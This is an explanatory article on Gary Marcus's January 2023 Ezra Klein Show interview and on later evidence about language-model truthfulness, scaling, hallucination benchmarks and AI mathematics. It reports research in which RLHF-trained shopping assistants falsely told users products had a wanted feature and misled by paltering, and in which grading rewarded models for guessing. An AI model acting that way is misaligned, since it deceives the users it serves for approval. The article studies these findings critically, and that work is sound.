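# "A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution": Gary Marcus on The Ezra Klein Show

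## The episode and the case Marcus made

*A Skeptical Take on the A.I. Revolution* is a 6 January 2023 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. In it, the columnist Ezra Klein talked with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI had released on 30 November 2022. Marcus argued that such systems have no grasp of truth, that making them larger would not give them one, and that in the meantime they would make misinformation very cheap to produce. He wanted research money to go to other designs.

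ChatGPT had been famous for five weeks. People were sharing screenshots of it explaining Marx's theory of surplus value in the style of a Taylor Swift song, or how to remove a sandwich from a video recorder in the style of the King James Bible. *Alexa down, ChatGPT up*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, noted that within a week of the release the New York Post was asking whether ChatGPT would eliminate Google, and The Atlantic had declared the college essay dead. Klein wrote in the show notes that amid the hype he wanted a sceptic's view of what the program was actually doing and what releasing it at scale would lead to.

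Marcus suited the role of skeptic because he was not opposed to AI itself. He was an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University and had founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought, and then a robotics company, Robust AI. In an earlier interview, the Carnegie Council's *Time for an Honest Scientific Discourse on AI & Deep Learning* (2021), he said he had wanted all his life for AI to work but disliked the way it had developed.

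Much of the conversation is on record in two places besides the Times's own transcript. Bownds (2023) published clips on his MindBlog in *A skeptical take on the AI revolution*, with cuts and without always labelling the speaker. Marcus reprinted several exchanges in an essay for ChatGPT's second anniversary.

### How a language model writes

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "The capital of France is", the model computes a probability for every possible next word, and "Paris" gets a much higher one than "Lyon" or "lovely". The program picks a likely word, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text until it has a full answer. It does not have to look up any facts about France to do this. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers, which changed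 the words it favoured, but it still produces its answers word by word.

Marcus called this autocomplete, and his example of how it goes wrong came from *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at N.Y.U., tested GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, on short stories. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the tests. In one story, you pour a spoonful of grape juice into your cranberry juice, cannot smell it because of a cold, feel very thirsty, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." Grape juice is harmless, but stories in which someone with a blocked nose drinks a doubtful mixture tend to end badly. According to Marcus and Davis, the model had followed the wording instead of working out whether the drink was safe.

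Marcus and Davis also reported that GPT-3 correctly chose "safe" when the prompt presented the story as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. An optimist could say that the model had the relevant knowledge about grape juice and failed on the first version only because of its wording. Marcus and Davis replied that users can't tell beforehand which wording will produce the right answer. Much of the later argument about Marcus is over whether a capacity counts when it appears under some wordings, or only when users can rely on it. Marcus has always held models to the stricter standard of reliability.

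### Pastiche without a world model

On the podcast, Marcus called the system underneath ChatGPT "the king of pastiche". He had worked out the phrase some weeks earlier in *How come GPT can seem so brilliant one minute*, where he discussed a passage in which the model recommended churros, the fried pastry, for surgery because their small size gives greater precision and control. Presumably nobody had ever written that, but many people have written that small instruments give surgeons more control. A language model represents words as lists of numbers, called embeddings, which place similar things close together. On Marcus's account, the model had roughly grouped churros with other small things, such as forceps, and so substituted one for the other. Each fragment of the passage derives from something a person wrote about the real world, so the prose is fluent, but the model matched properties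 to the wrong objects, which made the result absurd.

Marcus inferred this from the model's output. His post includes no measurements from inside the network, so the account is a hypothesis. Its main support is that it predicts the kind of mistake people were finding.

Marcus thought the model lacked a world model, an internal representation of things and how they relate, which a system can update and reason from. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) compares this to a video game, in which the program keeps a record of where a character is, how healthy she is and what she is carrying. The program updates the record when the player acts and uses it to work out what happens next. GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, gave little sign of doing anything similar. Given a prompt in which the speaker had dropped off clothes at the dry cleaner's yesterday, had not yet picked them up and wanted to know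 where they were, GPT-2 answered "my mom's house". Given six frogs on a log, of which two leave while three more join, it answered seventeen. The model had learned what sort of word belongs in each gap, a place or a number, without following what had happened in the story.

Klein asked whether human beings are kings of pastiche too. He said that if someone asked him about the Buddhist idea of emptiness, which he didn't really understand, he would give an average of what he had read and heard, in his own words. Marcus answered that for many of the things people talk about, though "not all of them", they have an internal model of something in the world. He said he was building a model of Klein as they spoke and trying to keep it up to date, whereas the machine was only putting pieces of text together.

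Marcus concedes in that answer that there are exceptions, and emptiness is plausibly one of them, since Klein had little more than words on the subject. So Marcus's contrast has to rest on ordinary cases, such as laundry, frogs and the person across the table, where people have something to check their words against. His answer also leaves open whether a network trained only on text might form such a model without anyone building it in.

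Klein then brought up Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had said "you are energy flowing through a neural network." If that is all a person is, a large enough artificial network might become the same sort of thing. Marcus heard "both mysticism and confusion" in this. He accepted the description in some sense but rejected what Altman drew from it. Evolution and the genome have carefully structured the brain's 150 or so different areas together, while OpenAI's networks are relatively unstructured. This difference blocks the inference from "brains are networks" to "this network will become like a brain", but it doesn't show that a plainer network must fail, since training might produce structure that nobody designed. To show that, Marcus needed evidence about what happens as networks grow.

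### Size, fluency and truth

Scaling means improving a model by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), more data and more computing power. Some researchers thought this alone would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any cognitive task a human can. Marcus told Klein that no law of the universe makes a network more humanlike as it gets larger. He said that scaling produces better approximations to the sound of language, but that "we're not actually making that much progress on truth".

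Marcus had set out his reasons ten months earlier in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), an essay for the magazine Nautilus. (Deep learning is the use of neural networks with many layers.) In 2020 Jared Kaplan and collaborators at OpenAI had found that language models improved in a regular way as they grew, and people had begun to speak of scaling laws. Marcus objected that the models were getting better at predicting words, which is not the same as comprehending them, and that the laws were only observed regularities, like the past doubling of computer-chip power, and could stop holding. He thought he already saw signs of this. Research at DeepMind on models larger than GPT-3 had found that the gains faltered on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and a 2022 Google paper had concluded, as Marcus read it, that greater size made such models more fluent but no more trustworthy.

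The title led many readers to think he was announcing the end of progress. He told Justin Hendrix, in *Humanity's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), that he had meant a serious impediment. Deep learning was turning up new discoveries every day, he said, but getting better on some measures does not mean getting better on all of them. That June he conceded a little more, after Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that newer models correctly answered many of the questions on Marcus's lists of failures. In a reply quoted in Alexander's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had gone up between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world", had gone away.

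This makes his position harder to test than it first appears. If answers can improve without the missing part, a falling error rate does not by itself refute him. A test has to be more specific, such as checking whether the mistakes persist in unfamiliar cases, or whether a model can avoid making things up when a user tells it to.

### Lies, bullshit and cheap text

Klein brought philosophy into the conversation by reading aloud from Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* (1988), which asks how bullshit differs from lying. A liar must think he knows the truth, because he is trying to lead you away from it, and to that extent he respects it. A bullshitter doesn't really care whether his statements are true, provided they serve his purpose, so bullshit can be perfectly accurate. Frankfurt compared it to a counterfeit, which may be an exact copy of the real thing and still be fake because of how it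 was made.

The comparison matters for ChatGPT because it removes the easy defence that the answers are often correct. Klein worried that the cost of bullshit was heading for zero while the cost of truthful or accurate information had not fallen at all. "It's exactly right," Marcus said in the exchange, which he later reprinted. He said the systems have "no conception of truth" and that their correct answers are a matter of luck. He added that telling ChatGPT at the start of a session to say only true things does not work, because it neither understands the instruction nor can follow it. The next day Nathan Labenz, a self-described AI obsessive, posted a long thread calling Marcus's knowledge of the models out of date.

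Marcus had used the word before without mentioning Frankfurt. At the end of their 2020 essay, he and Davis called GPT-3 a "fluent spouter of bullshit." The philosopher Raphaël Millière made the connection to Frankfurt a few weeks later, in Nautilus' *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (2020).

The concept does not fit a machine in every respect. Frankfurt's bullshitter hides the fact that he isn't trying to tell you the truth, and it is unclear what a language model could be hiding. A closer match is the woman in Frankfurt's essay who tells Wittgenstein that she feels like a run-over dog. She deceives nobody, but Wittgenstein objects because she has no idea how such a dog feels and is not trying to get it right. Philosophers have since separated "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference to the truth. *Machine Bullshit*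 (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measures this indifference with an index that is near 0 when a model's claims follow its own internal probabilities and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that systematically lied would also score near 0, consistent with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshitting.

For Marcus, the indifference became a public danger once text was cheap to produce. *AI's Jurassic Park moment*, his December 2022 essay cited in Klein's show notes, gives three reasons for alarm: the models are unreliable, they are easy to automate, and they cost so little to run that a propagandist, who would not mind the errors, could own one for less than Russian troll farms spent in a month in 2016. The podcast conversation covered the same ground. A reader might catch one fake news story with invented sources and data, but not ten thousand. The passage also suggests that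 people faced with endless authoritative-looking paragraphs will either believe all of it or give up and believe none. Bownds's clips leave the passage unlabelled, but the argument and some of the phrasing match Marcus's December essay.

### The remedy he favoured

Marcus ended the interview by calling for massive investment in new approaches to AI. Of these, he had argued longest for hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which join neural networks to explicit symbols, rules or programs.

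Marcus uses a small example to show what the symbolic part adds. A simple neural network is trained to copy binary numbers, so that 0010 gives 0010 and 1010 gives 1010, but only on even numbers, which all end in 0. It learns these perfectly and can also copy even numbers that were not in its training. Given 1111, a person answers 1111, but the network typically answers 1110, because the last digit was always 0 in training. The algebraic rule f(x) = x works for 1111 as well as for 1010, without any odd numbers in training, because x is a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number. The network in the example is a multilayer perceptron, a much simpler design than the one behind ChatGPT. Marcus offered the example as an illustration, and it does not by itself prove anything about larger systems.

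Rules alone would not be enough either, since rules don't explain how to learn. In the early 1990s, Marcus worked with the psychologist Steven Pinker at MIT, studying children who say "breaked" for "broke". They proposed that a child uses both a rule, add "-ed", and a memory for irregular verbs that works rather like a neural network. In 1999 Marcus and colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants could pick up a pattern such as "la ta ta" and recognise it in syllables they had never heard. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued from such evidence that minds manipulate symbols, and that the usual neural networks cannot extend a universal relation to cases far from their training. In *Rebooting AI* (2019), he and Davis applied the argument to engineering and to the question of which machines people could trust.

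By the 2022 essay, Marcus's case was largely practical. He wrote that much of what people know already exists in symbolic form, that it would be foolhardy to make a machine relearn all of it from scratch, and that symbols are better for arithmetic and easier to verify formally. He later told Communications of the ACM that language models resemble the fast, automatic side of human thinking and classical AI the deliberate side. His example of a working hybrid was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which searches a tree of possible moves and uses neural networks to judge the positions. This use of "hybrid" is broad enough to include systems with a very large learned component, so a later success that uses some search or code will not automatically show who was right.

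### Claims open to test

No experiment can settle whether a machine has a "conception" of truth until somebody says what it would do differently if it had one. Several of the things Marcus told Klein do have consequences that one can check:

- Models cannot restrict themselves to true statements. To test this, ask a model to answer only when it knows, then count its hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) along with its abstentions, the questions it declines.
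- Scaling will not fix reliability. The evidence here is how error rates change as models grow, especially on questions unlike those in the training data.
- Misinformation will surge. One can measure how much machine-written falsehood is circulating and, as a separate matter, whether it changes what anyone believes.
- AI needs new approaches. This fails if the old design becomes reliable with more of the same, and it is the hardest of the claims to judge, because people disagree about what counts as a new design.

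In the extracts that Bownds published, Marcus says of scaling that some things get better as the models develop "and some don't", and he names reliability and truthfulness as the ones that don't. This claim is narrower than a forecast that all progress would stop. A model that became dependably truthful just by getting bigger would contradict it, but one that became brilliant at mathematics and still invented facts would not. Elsewhere, Marcus made more specific predictions and attached dates to them.

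## Can language models be made truthful?

Nathan Labenz, a longtime fan of Klein's, found the episode frustrating. The next day, 7 January 2023, he posted a Twitter thread that, according to Marcus, drew nearly 700,000 views. Labenz granted that Marcus's claims had been accurate in 2020, maybe 2021, but argued that the labs had since found a training method that made models useful and, as a side effect, more truthful.

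### Labenz's case

On the podcast Marcus had mocked the idea that "scale is all you need". Labenz replied that OpenAI and other leading labs had not relied on scale alone for at least two years. His best evidence was InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI had made by training GPT-3 further. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power of the original training, plus tens of thousands of human ratings and demonstrations.

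The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it goes roughly like this:

1. A network learns to predict text in the ordinary way.
2. People write good answers to sample prompts. The network trains on these, and so learns to answer a request instead of just continuing it.
3. The network produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank them.
4. A second network, called the reward model, learns from the rankings to predict how highly people would rate a new answer.
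5. The lab adjusts the first network until it tends to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Labenz thought the third step would make language models more truthful over time, because wrong answers are no use to people, who rate them lower. He said that anyone who used ChatGPT seriously would find it usually right. He also pointed to Med-PaLM, a Google medical model that was approaching the performance of clinicians, though it still made more mistakes of memory and reasoning than they did.

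The most interesting research in the thread presented a method that could often use a model's internal activity to tell whether a statement was true, without any labelled examples. If the result holds up, something in the network separates true statements from false ones, whatever the model writes. This challenges the claim that models have "no conception of truth" more directly than a count of right answers would.

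Labenz acknowledged that RLHF teaches a model other values besides truth, and that simple versions of it, with no editorial oversight, create "a totally amoral product".

Marcus answered in his anniversary essay of November 2024 that hallucinations "may have declined, but they certainly haven't vanished". In September 2023 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, had offered to bet any sum that they would fall to the rate of human experts within months. Marcus repeated his 2023 remark that ChatGPT could not follow an instruction to say only true things, and added that Apple had since written "do not hallucinate" into the standing instructions of its own system, with little effect. His new example was a conversation about the film *Wicked*, in which ChatGPT invented an embarrassing episode in a real critic's career. When the user asked for a link, ChatGPT apologised and replied that there was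 nothing to link to.

One conversation can't show how common such inventions are, and Marcus conceded part of Labenz's claim when he allowed that there had been a decline. Marcus was also still asking for reliability, while Labenz was content with "usually right". But Labenz had proposed a mechanism that researchers can test.

### What raters can check

Both men admired a benchmark called TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models generally did worst, apparently because models that imitate human writing better also pick up more human misconceptions.

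The result supported Marcus on scaling. It didn't count against Labenz, because none of those models had gone through RLHF, which does seem to help with this kind of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists RLHF among the techniques that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can check claims of this kind, such as what knuckle-cracking does, by looking them up.

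Often, though, the rater has no way to check. Liang and colleagues studied that situation with a simulated shopping assistant. A user wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant has private information about the cheapest product, which says that the feature is present, says that it is absent, or leaves the matter open. The researchers ran 3,600 such scenarios, a third of each kind, on small Llama models (Meta's open models) before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this is how often the assistant told the user that the product had the feature:

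| What the assistant had been told | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The feature is absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The model had learned to say yes, which made it better in the first row and worse in the other two. Evaluators gave more than 80% of its responses the top rating, a much higher share than the original model received.

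The researchers used their bullshit index to test whether the model had lost track of the facts or had stopped reporting them. For each statement, *p* is the probability the model assigned to it being true when asked a multiple-choice question, and *y* is 1 if the model asserted the statement to the user and 0 if it denied it. The index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between *p* and *y*. On a scale from 0 to 1, it rose by 0.285 after RLHF (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues concluded that the model had mainly become uncommitted to reporting the truth, rather than confused about it.

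The misleading answers also did more damage. One kind, paltering, uses true statements to mislead, as when a seller mentions a fund's strong past returns but leaves out the high risks. Paltering's estimated harm to the user's final choice nearly doubled, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's utility scale.

These were small models, trained towards one narrow goal in a setting where a pleasing answer and a true one often conflict. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, paltering and the other forms of bullshit rose by only 8 to 10%, and people asked to label those forms agreed little with one another. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that RLHF made ChatGPT less truthful overall, but it does contradict Labenz's claim that progress on truth follows naturally from this kind of training. Raters reward truth when they know the answer or find it out before rating, and otherwise they reward whatever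 sounds good.

### Whether a model can be indifferent

The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater make the most careful version of Marcus's charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). They object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests a system that tries to perceive the world and sometimes misperceives it. They argue that a language model is built to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. It does the same thing whether its answer is true or false, so they think it is a mistake to call only the false answers malfunctions. In their view, this makes the model at least a "soft" bullshitter. They also see a case for calling it a "hard" one, if a system designed to pass for a sincere speaker can count as intending to mislead.

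Liang and colleagues disagree with writers who hold that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense. They propose to speak of a model's effective belief, meaning how it internally represents reality, and its effective intent, meaning the outcomes it prioritizes. On this view, indifference to truth is a matter of degree, and a model may have little of it. Before RLHF, the shopping assistant's claims followed its private information fairly closely, with an association of 0.575 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but afterwards the association fell to 0.269. If every language model were indifferent to truth simply because of how it is built, there would have been little association for the training to weaken. OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4 show a similar change. The model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched how often it was right before reinforcement learning, and matched less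 well afterwards.

Hicks and his co-authors could answer that a model can track the truth without any concern for it, as a barometer tracks the weather. That seems right, but the dispute is then about what "concern" means, and a model that only tracks the truth can still be quite useful to someone who wants accurate answers. The more important finding for Marcus's practical argument is that a model can contain a usable estimate of what is true and still output something else.

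### Why guessing pays

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, ran nearly the same test Marcus had described to Klein. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Their explanation has two parts, and the first concerns the base model, which is the network after it has learned to predict text. Some facts, such as spellings, follow a pattern that a network can learn, but birthdays don't. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents, while a less famous person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. The authors use an idea of Alan Turing's, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, we should expect the base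 model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always said "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but it would predict human text very poorly, because people state birthdays with confidence.

The proof covers any system that closely fits a body of text, whether or not it predicts one word at a time. The authors remark that the autocomplete description is no more significant than the fact that people also speak one word at a time. Marcus therefore had good reason to expect base models to make things up, though not because they are "just autocomplete". The mathematics also partly supports his complaint about truth. *Innovation* (2026) makes explicit that the earlier framework on which this work builds has no notion of truth apart from the documents. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

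Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that answers questions from a stored list, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else, so it never makes anything up. This leaves open why chatbots still make things up after further training.

The second part of the explanation is how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a date right, guessing earns a tenth of a point on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Guessing is still the better choice when the chance is 1%. Of ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine graded answers as all or nothing, and the tenth gave only partial credit for "I don't know". Labs want high scores on these tests, so they end up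 selecting models that guess instead of admitting ignorance.

The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *t* is 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points (the paper prints 2). A model that is 60% sure then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to abstain and score 0. At 80% it expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

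On this account, much of the problem comes from what the field chose to reward. That conclusion is convenient for people who work at OpenAI, but it can be tested. If it is right, labs that penalize guessing in training should get models that guess far less, without inventing a new kind of machine.

### How often models guessed in late 2026

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark with such a penalty, in November 2025. At the time, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to hallucinate on a difficult question than to answer it correctly. The current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering.

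The "hallucination rate" in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't give the right answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its sibling Gemini 4 Argon.

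It is easy to read 59% as meaning that more than half of what GPT-6.2 Astra says is false. Suppose instead that each model faces 100 questions and gets 60 right, which leaves 40 to which the rate applies:

| Model | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Refusals and partial answers | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 24 | 16 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 20 | 20 | 25% |
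| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 4 | 36 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 2 | 38 | 3% |

These shares apply only to hard questions of this kind, and other tests give very different numbers for the same model. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% and later the same day listed 2%. Artificial Analysis measured about 50% for that model.

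In reality the models don't all get 60 right. Carbon's accuracy was 58% and Argon's 48%, so some of Argon's low hallucination rate goes with knowing less, or with withholding answers it might have got right. Whether the caution is worth it depends on how much harm a mistake does. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported results from September, on an older set of questions, in which GPT-6 Astra got 63% correct with a hallucination rate of 51%, and Argon got 50% correct with a rate of 15%. The benchmark takes off one point for a wrong answer, so the two scored almost the same, 43 and 42. If it took off three points, as in the example above, GPT-6 Astra would drop to about 6 and Argon to about 28. Someone looking for ideas might reasonably prefer GPT-6 Astra, while a pharmacist might prefer Argon.

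Marcus wrote in 2024 that language models have an "inherent tendency" to hallucinate. The models here are all large language models, yet their rates range from 4% to 59%, which is hard to explain if the basic design fixes the rate at any particular level. Google's own Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in late 2025, on the older questions on which Argon later scored 15%. We can't tell from the scores what Google changed, so they don't confirm that grading was the cause, but they are what we would expect if it was. They also count against Marcus's strong claim to Klein that a model cannot hold itself to what it knows, since Argon nearly always does so on this test.

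A weaker version of his claim still holds. Argon's rate is low but not zero, and the test covers short factual questions, where refusals are easy to give and score. A long report with forty citations offers many more chances for error. Truthfulness also hasn't kept pace with general ability. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall intelligence index, but its hallucination rate rose from 50% to 59%.

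## Did progress stall, and did it need a hybrid design?

On Christmas Day 2022, twelve days before the podcast came out, Marcus published seven forecasts about GPT-4, which OpenAI had yet to release. He reprinted them in *Three years on, ChatGPT still isn't what it was cracked up to be* (2025). In shortened form:

- GPT-4 would be hard to control and would make stupid errors that nobody could fully predict.
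- Its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical world would be unreliable, and nobody could trust it for medical advice.
- Fluent hallucinations would still be common and easy to induce.
- Programmers could not reliably connect its output to other software, such as a database.
- It would not be AGI by itself. Without outside help it would not drive a car reliably, or beat Cicero, Meta's program for the negotiation game Diplomacy.
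- Getting it to follow human values would remain an unsolved problem.
- When AGI came, models like GPT-4 would be at most part of it. The whole would have more structure, more built-in knowledge and explicit tools for reasoning and planning.

Most of these forecasts were true of GPT-4 when it came out in March 2023. They were fairly hard to disprove, though, because words such as "reliably" and "common" set no measurable threshold. Marcus considers his forecast about AGI still pending.

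### Scoring the forecasts for 2024

In March 2024 Marcus posted seven more forecasts, all for that year. When the year ended, he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money". He added a possible caveat for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced in December but not released. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In the same review he said he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who had put far more money into OpenAI than he expected.

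Marcus then asked Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where AI researchers and forecasters argue, to criticise the list. Habryka turned each forecast into its opposite and asked which version better fitted what had happened. He scored them from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

| Marcus's forecast for 2024 | Habryka's score | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | There were more than 20, from over ten companies |
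| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | Reasoning models were a massive advance |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies competed hard on price |
| Very little moat (lasting advantage) for anyone | 0.8 | Mostly true, though the same companies stayed in front |
| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Plainly correct |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Adoption was among the fastest of any technology in US history |
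| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Nvidia and others made enormous profits |

That comes to 3.25 out of 7. Habryka thought that 4, or at a stretch 5, would also be defensible.

Marcus called the review "incredibly uncharitable". He said that companies had tried the technology but that trying it is not the same as adopting it, and that his point about profits concerned firms that build models, not chipmakers like Nvidia. He seems right about profits, and one commenter who otherwise sided with Habryka agreed with him on that. He was most annoyed about GPT-5, because he had taken a risk by saying it would not come. Another participant found that in January 2024 a prediction market had put the chance of GPT-5 arriving before 2025 at 76%, so Marcus's prediction was risky as well as correct.

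Marcus had predicted that there would be no massive advance, and added GPT-5 in brackets. What followed was more or less a big advance under another name, as reasoning models soon replaced the older kind at the top of the field. That made his broader claim false but left the one about GPT-5 true, so his supporters and critics can each claim to have been right, depending on which part of the prediction they use.

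### Klein changes his mind

Klein had been sympathetic to Marcus's scepticism, but by March 2025 he said he expected AGI within two to three years. He was speaking in an episode called *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI. Klein relied mostly on what people in industry and government were telling him, though he also mentioned a good experience with Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports.

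In *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, Marcus gave that timetable "almost zero chance". He disputed only the date, not Buchanan's definition of AGI. His most recent evidence was GPT-4.5, which he believed OpenAI had meant to call GPT-5. It had taken more than two years of work, received mixed reviews, and cost far more to use than its rivals.

His deeper reason came from a list of requirements in his 2001 book. An AGI should apply an abstraction to new cases however much they differ from its training, reason reliably with abstractions, keep track of individuals and their properties, and understand complex sentences. Multiplication tests the first requirement cleanly because the rule is the same for numbers of any length. OpenAI's o1-mini still failed to multiply numbers of around 20 digits, which a good scientific calculator does correctly every time. Nobody had found a principled solution to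 any of the four problems in 25 years, so Marcus thought it very unlikely that all four would be solved within three. He wrote that AI might soon replace average people in some tasks but would not replace the best humans in a few years.

Klein's three years run until March 2028, so the forecast about AGI is still open. The forecast about the best humans already looks less likely to hold.

### The critics' pattern

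A month before that exchange, the writer Benjamin Todd had argued that Marcus kept citing failures on tasks that the next model, or even a current one, could handle. In January 2020 Marcus published problems that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 could solve most of them. He then listed 15 problems for GPT-3, and GPT-4 could solve most of those. In February 2025 he asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, and it left some states out. Todd pointed out that Marcus had used the free version, which ran a model from the previous May. Todd gave the same request to o1, a reasoning model available for $20 a month, and got all fifty states.

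Casey Newton made a similar complaint in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*, describing such critics as "staring at the floor" of what AI can do while the people building it raise the ceiling. Marcus told Newton that companies train new models on the examples he publishes, so the models pass those and miss slight variations. That worry is reasonable for his older, more famous examples, but training on published examples can hardly explain the table of states, because OpenAI had released o1 before Marcus published the test.

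In November 2025 Marcus restated his position in a form that Todd's record doesn't contradict. He granted that GPT-5 was more impressive than the original ChatGPT and that newer models were more useful. But he saw "always the same failure modes" in hundreds of models from every company, which hallucinated, reasoned unreliably and were hard to control. He and Todd could both be right, because a kind of error can persist in every model while becoming rare enough that most people stop running into it, and for many jobs the rate is what matters. Marcus guessed that in many domains answers might be 80% correct and 20% absurd, which would rule out many jobs. He cited no measurement for this, so his essay doesn't establish how common the failures still were.

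### Mathematics in 2026

Unsolved problems in research mathematics test Marcus's explanation better than more puzzles would, because they have no published answers for a model to train on.

Scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, have risen quickly. When its hardest section, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. Epoch had revised the tier in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to explain most of the 90-point rise.

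AI also started helping to solve open problems in mathematics. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* mentions AI contributions to dozens of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a solution to one of the seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down, and the proof shows that it can.

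According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), some 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours and produced about 130 billion tokens (units of text), or 13 million per agent. That many tokens would cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

The credit is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been nearing a solution to the same problem with the help of AI tools, including OpenAI's. OpenAI says it started work after hearing rumours on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster believes the company, or its agents, had more information about his approach than it has admitted. OpenAI denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. The dispute matters for judging the agents because a good hint about the method could have saved them a lot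 of searching.

The Riemann hypothesis fell ten weeks later. It is a statement about where a certain function equals zero, and it gives the tightest possible control over how many prime numbers there are below a given size. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a proof checker, which is a program that verifies every step of a formally written proof. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after volunteers had confirmed four things:

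1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it there.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. The code proves that statement and not some similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

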